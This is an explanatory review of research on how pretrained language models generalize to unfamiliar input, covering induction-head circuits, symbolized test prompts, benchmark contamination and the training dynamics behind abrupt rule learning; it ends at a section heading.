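# Mechanistic explanations of out-of-distribution generalization in pretrained language models

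## Attention heads, induction and the question of generalization

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Such models sometimes do well on input unlike anything in that text, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. For example, when a prompt uses meaningless symbols in place of names or labels, the model may still infer from the prompt alone what each symbol stands for. Input from the same distribution as the training data is called in-distribution (ID). The label OOD is of little use unless one specifies how the input differs from the training data. The difference may be unfamiliar names in an ordinary sentence, for example, or the length of a list of ordinary words that is far longer than any list in training.

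Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) point out in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* that classical statistical theory assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, and gives no general reason to expect this kind of success on a different distribution unless the model is first adapted. One proposed explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. It holds that the model contains small components that carry out general rules, which apply to new material as readily as to old. The standard example is a pair of components that together copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

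In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analyzed very small models and found this pair of components in them. They named the second component the "induction head" and reported that large models contain many induction heads built in the same basic way.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score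 for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Layers only add to the stream, so the vector at any position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written there. What one layer writes stays unless a later layer cancels it. An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the stream has, so different pieces of information can occupy different subspaces (sets of directions within the same vector) with little interference. Induction depends on this because one position has to hold the identity of both its own token and the previous one.

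A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work side by side and move information from earlier positions to the current one. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position on its own. For a head at position $t$, and leaving out a scaling constant, the computation is

$$\text{head}(x)_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,x_s,\qquad A_{t,s}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(x_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_s\right)$$

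where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") gives a score to each pair of positions. The softmax function then converts the scores for position $t$ into positive weights that sum to one. When most of the weight falls on one position, the head "attends" to it. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head picks up there and in what form it adds the result to the stream at $t$.

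Where an attention head attends is separate from what information it moves, as Elhage and colleagues show with a thought experiment on a model that has attention heads but no MLPs. If we record every attention weight in one run and freeze those weights in a second, the final scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All of the model's nonlinearity therefore lies in how it chooses where to attend.

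"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) limits its detailed analysis to attention-only transformers with at most two layers. It explains little about MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention heads can therefore be expected to explain only some of a large model's behaviors.

### What a model can do without induction

The simplest transformer, which has no layers, predicts the next token from the current token alone. At best, it can reproduce a table of word-pair frequencies, in which "Obama" often follows "Barack".

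With one attention layer, the model can also use rules of the form "A … B C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B. Much of what their one-layer models learned was crude copying, and by one summary measure 10 of the 12 heads in a model were copying heads. But these heads copy a token only to places where learned statistics already make it plausible. The rules also interfere with one another. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to favor both "in mind" and "at bay" must also favor "in bay" and "at mind". This is because the QK matrix links "keep" with the preposition and the OV matrix links "keep" with the final word, but nothing in the head links all three.

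All of this amounts to a very large table of associations between particular tokens. There is no reason to expect the table to hold a useful entry for tokens that never appeared together in training.

### Induction on the sequence A B C A

With a second attention layer, a model can use a different procedure. Given the sequence A B C A, where the letters stand for any three tokens, it can predict B by applying the rule "what followed A last time will follow it again". Two heads are enough to carry out this rule.

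The head in the first layer is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it. Its OV matrix writes a transformed copy of the information at that earlier position into a spare subspace of the residual stream. When B follows A, the residual stream at B's position therefore encodes that the previous token was A.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
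|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Mark from the first-layer head | none | A came before | B came before | C came before |
| Does the mark match the current token, A? | no | yes | no | no |

The head in the second layer is the induction head. At position 4, its QK matrix compares the token there, A, with the marks at all positions up to that point. Only the mark at position 2 matches, so nearly all the attention goes there. Position 1 gets little attention even though it holds A, because the comparison uses the marks, not the tokens themselves. The head's OV matrix then copies the identity of the token at position 2, B, into the stream at position 4, which raises the score of B as the next token. If A had not occurred before, the head would have attended by default to the first token of the text and contributed almost nothing.

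One can see from the matrices why A and B need never have appeared together. Write $a$ for the vector of token A. The attention score that picks out position 2 contains the term

$$a^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,a$$

in which the superscripts number the layers. It compares A with a copy of A, and it is large as long as the product of the two matrices carries a token's vector to something close to itself. B does not enter into it. The copying step, in turn, involves B and has nothing to do with A. No quantity in the circuit concerns the pair. The walkthrough *induction heads illustrated* gives the case of a person who appears nowhere in the training data: once the full name has occurred in the prompt, the first name is enough for the model to predict the surname.

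A table of word pairs cannot do this. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the table has no count for a pair that never occurred in training. The more basic problem, which more data would not fix, is that the table stops changing when training ends, so it gives the same prediction after A whether or not B has just followed A in the current text. Tables of longer sequences are even less practical. Song and colleagues note that a model based on frequencies of token sequences needs a number of estimates that grows exponentially with the length of the segment to copy. Even a toy vocabulary of 64 tokens gives more than $10^{18}$ possible segments of length ten.

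To test the procedure on text without ordinary statistics, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times. The induction heads of their two-layer model attended where the rule predicts. In this input, the order of the tokens is out of distribution, but the tokens themselves are not, because training has shaped a vector for each one. The input also keeps the one regularity the rule depends on, which is that sequences recur. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) state more generally, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, that induction heads can work out of distribution as long as the local statistics early in a text are representative of those later on.

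Real induction heads don't match the diagram exactly. The OV matrix has to pass B through the head's 64 or 128 dimensions, so the copy is compressed, and induction on "any tokens at all" is presumably an idealization. Olsson and colleagues allow that some induction heads may specialize in certain kinds of A or B. After correcting a software bug, Elhage and colleagues found that two induction heads in their small model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Saanum (2025) reports heads that use the tokens before an earlier occurrence of A to choose which occurrence to follow.

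In larger models, induction heads can also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that early-layer induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, often copy literally, while some in the middle layers match by similarity. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", one of these middle-layer heads attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. Its QK matrix matches the vowel sound, and its OV matrix copies just as a literal induction head's would. I would not assume that such a head generalizes as well as a literal one, because the model must have learned how a new word sounds before the head can match it, while literal matching requires only that a token resemble itself.

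### Circuits, composition and in-context learning

The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit, a small set of model components and their connections that researchers claim produces some behavior. The two heads are connected by composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. There are three kinds of composition, depending on whether the earlier head affects the later head's queries, keys or values. Induction normally uses K-composition, since the previous-token head's marks serve as keys. *induction heads illustrated* also describes a Q-composition version, which moves information about positions instead and seems to form less easily. Observing the copying behavior is therefore not enough to determine which circuit produces it.

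In-context learning can mean doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues instead measure it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They argue that induction heads produce most of this improvement, with causal evidence in small models and mainly correlational evidence in large ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests both kinds and finds that disabling induction heads does more damage to the token-prediction measure, while disabling function-vector heads (heads whose output carries a representation of the task itself) does more damage to learning from examples.

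Experiments in this field often use ablation or activation patching. Ablation disables a component to see whether the behavior depends on it. Activation patching replaces an activation (an intermediate vector the model computes) in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, to see what information it carries.

### Three claims about a circuit

Attributing a pretrained model's success on unfamiliar input to a circuit like this involves three claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

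The most modest claim is that the circuit exists. Attention patterns on repeated random tokens, together with an analysis of the weights, can support this claim well, but they don't show whether the circuit plays any role in the task being studied.

The existence of a circuit is poor evidence that a behavior depends on it. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) disabled the induction heads of three pretrained models. The models' accuracy at completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" fell by only 1, 3 and 1 percentage points.

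The most ambitious claim is that the circuit explains why the model succeeds on new data in particular. Showing that the model needs the circuit is not enough to establish this. A model stripped of its token embeddings will fail on every input, familiar or not, yet no one would say the embeddings explain why it generalizes. Explaining why performance survives a given change in the input requires knowing that the model follows a rule that the change leaves intact.

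Accuracy on familiar data does not show whether a model will generalize out of distribution, because very different mechanisms can produce the same accuracy. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) considers a copying task that a transformer can solve in two ways. It can form an induction head, or learn that the answer tends to appear at a certain position in the training sequences and attend there. The positional shortcut can be almost perfect in distribution, but it performs poorly on sequences with a length or structure that training did not include.

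A plausible description of a head may also fail to hold for all the inputs it is meant to cover. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens into which their model splits a year, such as "1" and "776" for 1776. Individual examples suggested that the head covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

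## Building a test that is outside the training distribution

To explain why a model succeeds on unfamiliar input, researchers need input that really is unfamiliar. This is easy to arrange for a small model they train themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained on TinyStories, a corpus of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Researchers can then add typos to any share of the words in a test story and know exactly how it differs from the training data. The model processes text one character at a time, so a typo does not change how the text splits into tokens.

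Researchers do not have this kind of control with a pretrained model, because its training corpus is vast and many developers do not publish it. Song and colleagues built prompts from arbitrary symbols so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. That is plausible, but they do not report searching any corpus to confirm it.

Even proof that a prompt is absent from the corpus would not show that it is out of distribution. The sentence "Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to" may well be absent, but training text contains many sentences like it. A prompt can also follow a familiar rule with unfamiliar tokens, as when a strange symbol replaces a name in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

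One could try to measure how far a test is from the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal D_{\text{train}},\mathcal D_{\text{test}})+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

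where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test data, and $B$ is the largest loss possible. If the training distribution could never have produced any of the test prompts, the distance is 1. The bound is then at least $2B$, which is no information at all, because the loss cannot exceed $B$. This holds equally for a sentence with two names replaced and for a task that no one has ever written down. A single number for distance therefore can't replace a description of what has changed.

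In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) define a shift relative to the task instead of the training data. They argue that the training distribution is often inaccessible, and that even with access to it, one would not know which of its features the model uses. Their ordinary prompts use wording and values that are common in pretraining corpora, and their OOD prompts change something that should not affect how one solves the task. This definition is workable, but success on such a test shows only that the model can handle an irrelevant change. Training may have included similar changes.

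### Four kinds of novelty

Zhao and colleagues sort shifts into task, length and format, and they separate new combinations of known steps from new steps. Distinguishing four kinds of novelty helps in judging an explanation based on copying circuits.

| What is new | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or labels | Symbols in place of names | Apply a known rule to other tokens |
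| Length | Copying 25 tokens after training on 10 to 19 | Keep applying a known rule for longer |
| Combination of steps | Two known operations in an untrained sequence | Chain steps it has learned |
| Task | An operation absent from training | Work out a rule it has not learned |

A test can combine more than one kind of shift. Song and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurs twice, and some tokens were much more common than others. In the OOD test, all tokens were equally likely and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long. Success on this test shows that a model can handle both changes together, but a failure would not have shown which change caused it.

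New combinations can be much harder than new tokens. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models trained on three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row and were then tested on the fourth. They produced the whole chain of steps and the answer correctly 0.01% of the time, compared with 100% for sequences they had trained on. Because these models had trained only on a narrow range of artificial data, their failure does not show that a large pretrained model would fail as well.

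In the same experiment, scoring only the final answers would have made the models appear to generalize perfectly to a new order of operations. When they were trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other, they always gave the right answer but never the right steps. The two operations lead to the same result in either order, so a model could repeat the sequence it knew and still produce the correct string.

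Counterfactual tasks use familiar tokens but change the rule. In base nine, for instance, the correct completion of "15 + 27 =" is 43 rather than 42. Off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the prompt is one too high, is a similar case. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by Wu and colleagues is an early and influential collection of such tasks, and Song and colleagues cite it among the precedents for their own prompts. A model that follows a habit learned in training will give a specific wrong answer, so these tasks can separate recall from rule-following better than changing names can. They are less suited to testing whether a known rule extends to new tokens, because they change the rule.

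### Replacing names and labels with symbols

Song and colleagues built their main language tests by extending a method that Frieda Rong introduced in 2021. It turns an ordinary prompt into a symbolized prompt. For indirect object identification (IOI), the conversion goes as follows:

1. Start from "Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to", for which the correct completion is "Matthew".
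2. Choose two arbitrary symbol strings, say `&^` and `@%`.
3. Replace both occurrences of "Anna" with `&^`.
4. Replace "Matthew" with `@%`, in the prompt and in the answer.

The result is "Then, `&^` and `@%` went to the station. `&^` gave a basketball to", with `@%` as the correct completion. The model can no longer use anything it has learned about the two names, including that they are names. The number of tokens may have changed, since a tokenizer may split a symbol string differently from a name. Everything else stays the same: the sentence around the symbols, the order in which the two parties appear, the repetition of one of them, and the rule that the recipient is the one who isn't repeated. Punctuation marks are common in text and computer code, but using them to stand for people is new.

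*Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?*, a talk by Zhong (2025), one of the three authors, gives the format of the IOI prompts in its slides as subject, object, subject, with the object as the answer. If all the prompts keep to this order, a model could score 100% by always choosing the second party named, without detecting that the subject is repeated. Adding prompts in which Matthew gives the basketball to Anna would make this strategy fail.

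The other symbolized test concerns categories. An ordinary prompt lists objects with their categories, such as "baseball is sport, celery is plant, sheep is animal", and ends with "lettuce is". In the symbolized version, the list might read "baseball is `@%`, celery is `!&`, sheep is `#@`", and the correct completion after "lettuce is" becomes `!&`. Each prompt in the experiment contains 20 examples. This test requires more than IOI does because the word "lettuce" need not have occurred earlier in the prompt. The model has to use what it learned in training to recognize that lettuce resembles celery, then find the symbol for celery, whose meaning is given only in the prompt.

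Zhong tested six models on 100 prompts of each type before intervening on their heads. With ordinary names and category words, every model had an accuracy of 1.00 on both tasks.

| Model | Symbolized IOI (chance 0.50) | Symbolized categories (chance 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Falcon2-11B | 0.96 | 0.82 |
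| Llama3-8B | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Symbols make the category task clearly harder for every model. They hardly affect IOI for most models: Llama3-8B got a single prompt wrong, and Falcon-7B's accuracy didn't fall at all. Falcon-7B could be following a rule that works on any token, or the prompts could be more like its training data than they look. Accuracy can't distinguish these two explanations. A fall in accuracy shows that a change made the task harder for the model, but not that the prompts are absent from its training data.

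Chance level matters most for Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, which both scored 0.45. With three categories, guessing gives about 33 correct answers in 100 and reaches 45 only about one time in a hundred. Both models therefore probably do better than guessing, but there is much less success to explain than in Llama3-8B. The chance level also depends on the scoring. Song and colleagues describe the category task as multiple choice in their main text, but in their appendix they count an answer as correct only if the model predicts every token. Under that stricter rule, guessing would score close to zero.

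### Word problems with symbols and random numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics questions. Song and colleagues took 12 of its questions with their worked solutions and turned them into templates, from which they generated a test called GSM8K-rand. In one of the original questions, Jerry cuts up 8 pine trees, 3 maples and 4 walnuts, which yield 80, 60 and 100 logs each. The template has blanks for Jerry, the kinds of tree and the numbers. A program fills the names from a pool of 40 sets of symbols and picks numbers with one to three digits. The new question may then be how many logs `&*` gets from 7 `@^` trees at 90 logs each, 4 `#@` trees at 63 and 4 `!&` trees at 70. The answer is

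$$7\times 90+4\times 63+4\times 70=1162$$

and the steps are the same as those that lead to 1,220 in the original. Each prompt contains ten worked examples before the question.

One would expect the unfamiliar version to be harder, if anything. The accuracies before any intervention go the other way:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K-rand |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.59 | 0.87 |
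| Llama3-70B | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The appendix explains that Song and colleagues picked the 12 questions from those Llama2-7B had answered correctly, so that accuracy would start higher and any loss after removing heads would be easier to see. This is a sensible way to avoid a test that is too hard, but it makes GSM8K-rand the easier set, so a comparison between the two sets mixes the effects of familiarity and difficulty.

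The selection may even hide a drop in accuracy caused by the symbols and random numbers. Llama2-7B had solved all 12 originals but solved only 29% of the questions generated from them. Some of this drop would occur anyway, because a model that is right 11% of the time will get some questions right by luck and miss them on a second try. Testing the same 12 templates with ordinary names would show how much the symbols contribute to the drop.

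Another problem is that the worked examples come from the same 12 templates as the final question, and the appendix does not say whether the final question's template is excluded from them. If a prompt uses ten different templates for its examples and draws the question at random from all 12, then five out of six prompts contain a full solution to the same problem with different symbols and numbers. The model would still have to do the arithmetic, but it could copy the plan of the solution. That would make the test set easier, and performance on it would depend more on copying than mathematical reasoning generally does.

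### Changing the wording and leaving the task intact

Huang and colleagues tested smaller departures from ordinary prompts, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They changed each of five tasks in two ways. The tasks were IOI, judging whether a price lies in a given range, naming the country of a city, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter.

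| Task | Change to the prompt | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Names of Chinese poets | 98% → 83% |
| IOI | Rephrased as a question about a story | 98% → 71% |
| Price range | Lira sign for dollar sign | 96% → 91% |
| Price range | Typos and shorthand, such as "b/t" for "between" | 96% → 80% |
| Country of a city | Field names in another language | 90% → 86% |
| Country of a city | Both examples from the same country | 90% → 78% |
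| Exam questions | Options named Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta | 65% → 60% |
| Exam questions | An added option, "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% |
| Harry Potter | A longer passage to identify | 97% → 96% |
| Harry Potter | A reworded request | 97% → 92% |

Huang and colleagues chose changes that noticeably lower accuracy, so these figures do not estimate how fragile the model is in general. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the details of the change. In the city task, accuracy fell by one point, to 89%, when both examples came from Vietnam, and to 72% when both came from Suriname.

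Some of the changes may also alter the task. The ordinary IOI prompt is an explicit request for the name that is not repeated, while the rephrased one is a short story followed by a question about which of two characters is likely to receive the object. The correct name is the same, but a model can find it in the first prompt by comparing strings, whereas the second depends more on understanding what happened. The fall from 98% to 71% may therefore reflect a different task as well as different wording. The version with Chinese names also ends with "Answer:", where the original ends with a partly written sentence for the model to complete, so the names may not account for the whole fall to 83%.

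Scores on the exam questions need a correction for chance, because adding a fifth option lowers a random guesser's expected score from 25% to 20%. That drop is half the size of the model's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a benchmark's format and scoring rule as part of its distribution, along with the prompts. On this view, changing from four options to five is itself a distribution shift.

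A test can also be so hard that disabling part of a model can barely lower its score. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested three intact models on continuing repeated synthetic sequences. The top prediction was correct 4.05% of the time for Pythia 1B, 1.00% for OLMo 1B and 4.80% for OLMoE 1B-7B. Disabling part of OLMo 1B therefore can't lower its score by more than one percentage point, however important that part may be.

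### Searching the corpus

When a model's training data are public, as with Pythia and OLMo, researchers can search them for test items. The usual method, searching for matching strings, misses a great deal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They converted 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data into vectors that represent meaning, found the passages closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

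Every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a harder set called CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Even verbatim copies got through. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared in one of Olmo 3's training sets, an error its developers have since fixed.

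Such duplicates can raise scores even on questions that have no duplicate in the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. With only 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Fine-tuning on passages that were only similar in topic brought almost no gain.

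They also tested the fine-tuned models on related benchmarks and found that the improvement mostly did not extend beyond the original benchmark. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control for MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, which weakens this evidence. A model that can barely do the control task may fail to improve on it for reasons unrelated to how it generalizes.

A search for the exact strings in symbolized prompts would probably find nothing, but this would be only weak evidence that the test is OOD. A better search would look for text in which arbitrary symbols stand for people or categories, such as puzzles, algebra problems and computer code. Its results would still depend on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By this definition, an ordinary sentence about Anna and Matthew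 is a duplicate of its symbolized version if the model learns from it a rule that applies to any token, but not if the model learns facts about names. We cannot tell from the corpus text alone which of these the model learns, because that depends on its internal computation.

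## Working out how two attention layers compose

To study the internal computation behind copying, Song and colleagues first trained a model on synthetic sequences, keeping it small enough to analyze. They then proposed that large pretrained models connect their attention heads in a similar way, and tested this by editing the models' weights.

### The copying experiment

The small model has a vocabulary of only 64 tokens, and every training sequence is 64 tokens long. Song and colleagues generate each sequence in four steps:

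1. Choose a length from 10 to 19, all equally likely.
2. Draw that many tokens independently from a power-law distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. These tokens form a segment.
3. Place two copies of the segment at random positions that do not overlap.
4. Fill the remaining positions with tokens from the same distribution.

Each training step uses 50 new sequences, so the model gains nothing by remembering old ones. Only the second copy of the segment is predictable, apart from overall token frequencies. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Its error is the share of wrong predictions in the second copy, excluding its first few tokens, because nothing yet shows that a copy has begun. The OOD test makes all tokens equally likely and lengthens the segment to 25 tokens.

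Training has two phases. In the "weak learning phase", the model learns which tokens are common and predicts the most common one whatever came before it. This lowers the ID error but not the OOD error, because the OOD test has no common tokens. Around step 2,000, after about 100,000 sequences, both errors drop abruptly and the "rule-learning phase" begins. Song and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop in three larger models: one with MLPs, one with four layers of four heads, and one with eight layers of eight heads.

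A one-layer model never got past weak learning in 20,000 steps. By then, its predicted probabilities matched the power law almost exactly on both ID and OOD sequences. This fits the earlier account, in which induction needs two layers.

The longer segment makes the OOD test only slightly harder, if at all. An induction head copies one token at a time, so the same mechanism works for 25 tokens. The distance between the two copies, 25 to 38 positions in the OOD test, also falls within the training range of 10 to 53. After training, the model makes fewer errors on the OOD sequences than on the ID ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to the stronger signal from a longer repetition. The even distribution of tokens probably also helps by making chance repeats rarer, since a token that occurs five times in a sequence gives an induction head five places to look. The test does show that the two-layer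 model, unlike the one-layer model, is not simply relying on token frequencies.

### Scores for heads and for pairs of heads

Song and colleagues tracked several scores during training to see what changes around step 2,000. Two of them describe where heads attend. Let $A_{t,s}$ be the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens, let $\mathcal I$ be the positions in the second copy of the segment, and let $D$ be the distance between the two copies. The scores are then

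$$\text{previous-token score}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}A_{t,t-1},\qquad \text{induction score}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}A_{t,\,t-D+1}$$

averaged over many sequences. In A B C A, the second A is at position 4 and $D$ is 3, so the induction score counts the attention to position 2, where B is. Song and colleagues compute the previous-token score on uniformly random tokens, so that a head can't score highly just by linking tokens that often go together.

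The other two scores compare the weights of the two layers. The diagonal score uses $M=W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$, the product that matches tokens with marks:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i}(M_{ii})-\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}(M_{ij})}{\operatorname{sd}_{i,j}(M_{ij})}$$

A high score means that $M$ resembles a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, so each token matches itself best. For the subspace matching score, let the columns of $V$ be the ten directions in which the first-layer OV matrix writes most strongly (its top left singular vectors), and the columns of $U$ the ten directions that the second-layer QK matrix reads most strongly for its keys (its top right singular vectors). The score is

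$$\sigma_{\max}(U^{\top}V)$$

the largest singular value of the product. It equals the cosine of the angle between the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each subspace.

A small example shows how the diagonal becomes attention. Suppose the token vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, the first head attends only to the previous token, and $M$ is 4 times the identity. Suppose also that the second head compares the current token only with the marks. At the end of A B C A, only the mark at B's position matches the current token, so that position scores 4 and the other three score 0. The attention on B is therefore

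$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+3}\approx 0.95$$

and it would be the same for any other three tokens whose vectors meet these conditions. It does depend on the length of the text, however. With 63 competing positions instead of 3, the attention on B falls to 0.46, and it takes a multiple of about 7 to bring it back to 0.95.

The diagonal score does not reflect this difference. It is $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9, for any positive multiple of the 64-by-64 identity matrix, because it measures how cleanly tokens match themselves relative to the other entries, not how strongly. Song and colleagues therefore also use the token vectors directly to calculate how often a token's own vector gives the highest matching score.

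The subspace matching score needs a baseline because it measures only the best-aligned pair of directions. In a 64-dimensional space, two random ten-dimensional subspaces contain a pair with a cosine of roughly 0.7. The baseline is much lower in wider models, at around 0.2 for ten-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Averaging the cosines of all ten principal angles lowers the 64-dimensional baseline to about 0.4, and Song and colleagues report that this average behaves much like the original score.

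### What causes the sudden change

All these scores rise sharply at about when the model starts to generalize. The first head becomes a previous-token head, the second becomes an induction head, and the weights that connect them become aligned. This is good evidence that the trained model copies by induction. However, Song and colleagues measured this training run without intervening in it, so we can't tell from the scores which change led to which.

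Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training. Their model sees two images, each followed by its label, and must then label a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels are random in each sequence, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt. For a long time it picks one of the two labels at random. Accuracy then rises abruptly from 50% to 99.99% as induction heads form, and the model also does well on image classes that were not in its training data.

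Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which supplies a working part of the circuit from the start and leaves the model to learn the rest. They did this with a single head in the second layer.

| Part supplied from the start | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then an abrupt drop over about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
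| The whole previous-token head | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying by the induction head | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | A fairly smooth decline |
| The previous-token head and matching | A smooth decline |

They conclude that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of the current token with the marks, and the copying of the label. Each part improves smoothly when the other two are in place. A product of three numbers, $abc$, behaves similarly if all three start near zero. The gradient that would increase $a$ is proportional to $bc$, which is also near zero, so all three numbers barely change for a while and then change quickly together. If Song and colleagues' model learned this way, we would expect its scores to jump together, and the order in which they rose would be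 weak evidence about cause.

Perfect attention to the previous token made little difference, which may be surprising because researchers often use this attention pattern to track the circuit's formation. But the head must also copy information from that token into a form the second layer can use.

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) instead built the circuit by hand. Reddy first trained a two-layer network on a similar task, with eight labelled items in each prompt and 32 possible labels. The network first learned to guess among the labels in the prompt, then later, abruptly, learned which one was right. Reddy then replaced the two layers with an idealized induction head with only three adjustable numbers, followed by a trainable classifier. One number sets how strongly each position attends to the previous one. Another, which corresponds to the 4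 in the example above, sets how strongly the current token matches the marks. The last sets how much the model attends to labels in general.

This reduced model also changes abruptly, even when Reddy fixes the last number at zero. So, at least in this model, the induction head can form without the model first learning to attend to labels in general. The marks go into a spare subspace that Reddy built into the model and calls a "buffer". The result therefore shows that a separate subspace is enough for induction, but not that trained models have one.

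### How varied the training data must be

Song and colleagues also restricted the repeated segments to a fixed pool. With a pool of 1,000 segments, the model still learned to copy. With 750 it took longer, and with fewer than about 740 it failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps. Models trained on small pools could still reach a low ID error by memorizing the segments. In a model trained on 100 segments, both heads attended along fixed diagonals regardless of where the repetition was in an OOD sequence.

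The figure of 740 applies to this model, task and amount of training. A longer run might well succeed with a smaller pool. Singh and colleagues' model learned a rule that works for new images after training on only 50 image classes, because the labels changed from one sequence to the next, leaving no fixed answer to memorize.

Reddy argues that memorization and induction compete. Whichever lowers the loss first leaves little for the other to reduce. More classes slow memorization, and more examples of the relevant class in each prompt make induction easier to learn, so both changes favor induction.

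More variety can also delay induction, however. Singh and colleagues found that more image classes delayed the matching part of the circuit, and that more labels delayed the copying part. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measures a similar delay on a recall task that an induction head can solve. The number of training steps before the model begins to succeed follows

$$T=0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

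where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling the vocabulary makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it nearly five times as long.

These results are compatible if variety helps where memorization is a viable alternative to learning the rule, and otherwise just makes the rule harder to learn. Pretraining text contains plenty to memorize, but much of it is also rare. When Reddy made the frequency of a class inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly how word frequencies behave, the network memorized the most common classes and could still use the prompt for new ones. A pretrained model would therefore probably learn to do both as well, but a vocabulary of 64 tokens is too small to show how much variety a real corpus has to contain.

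### The common bridge representation hypothesis

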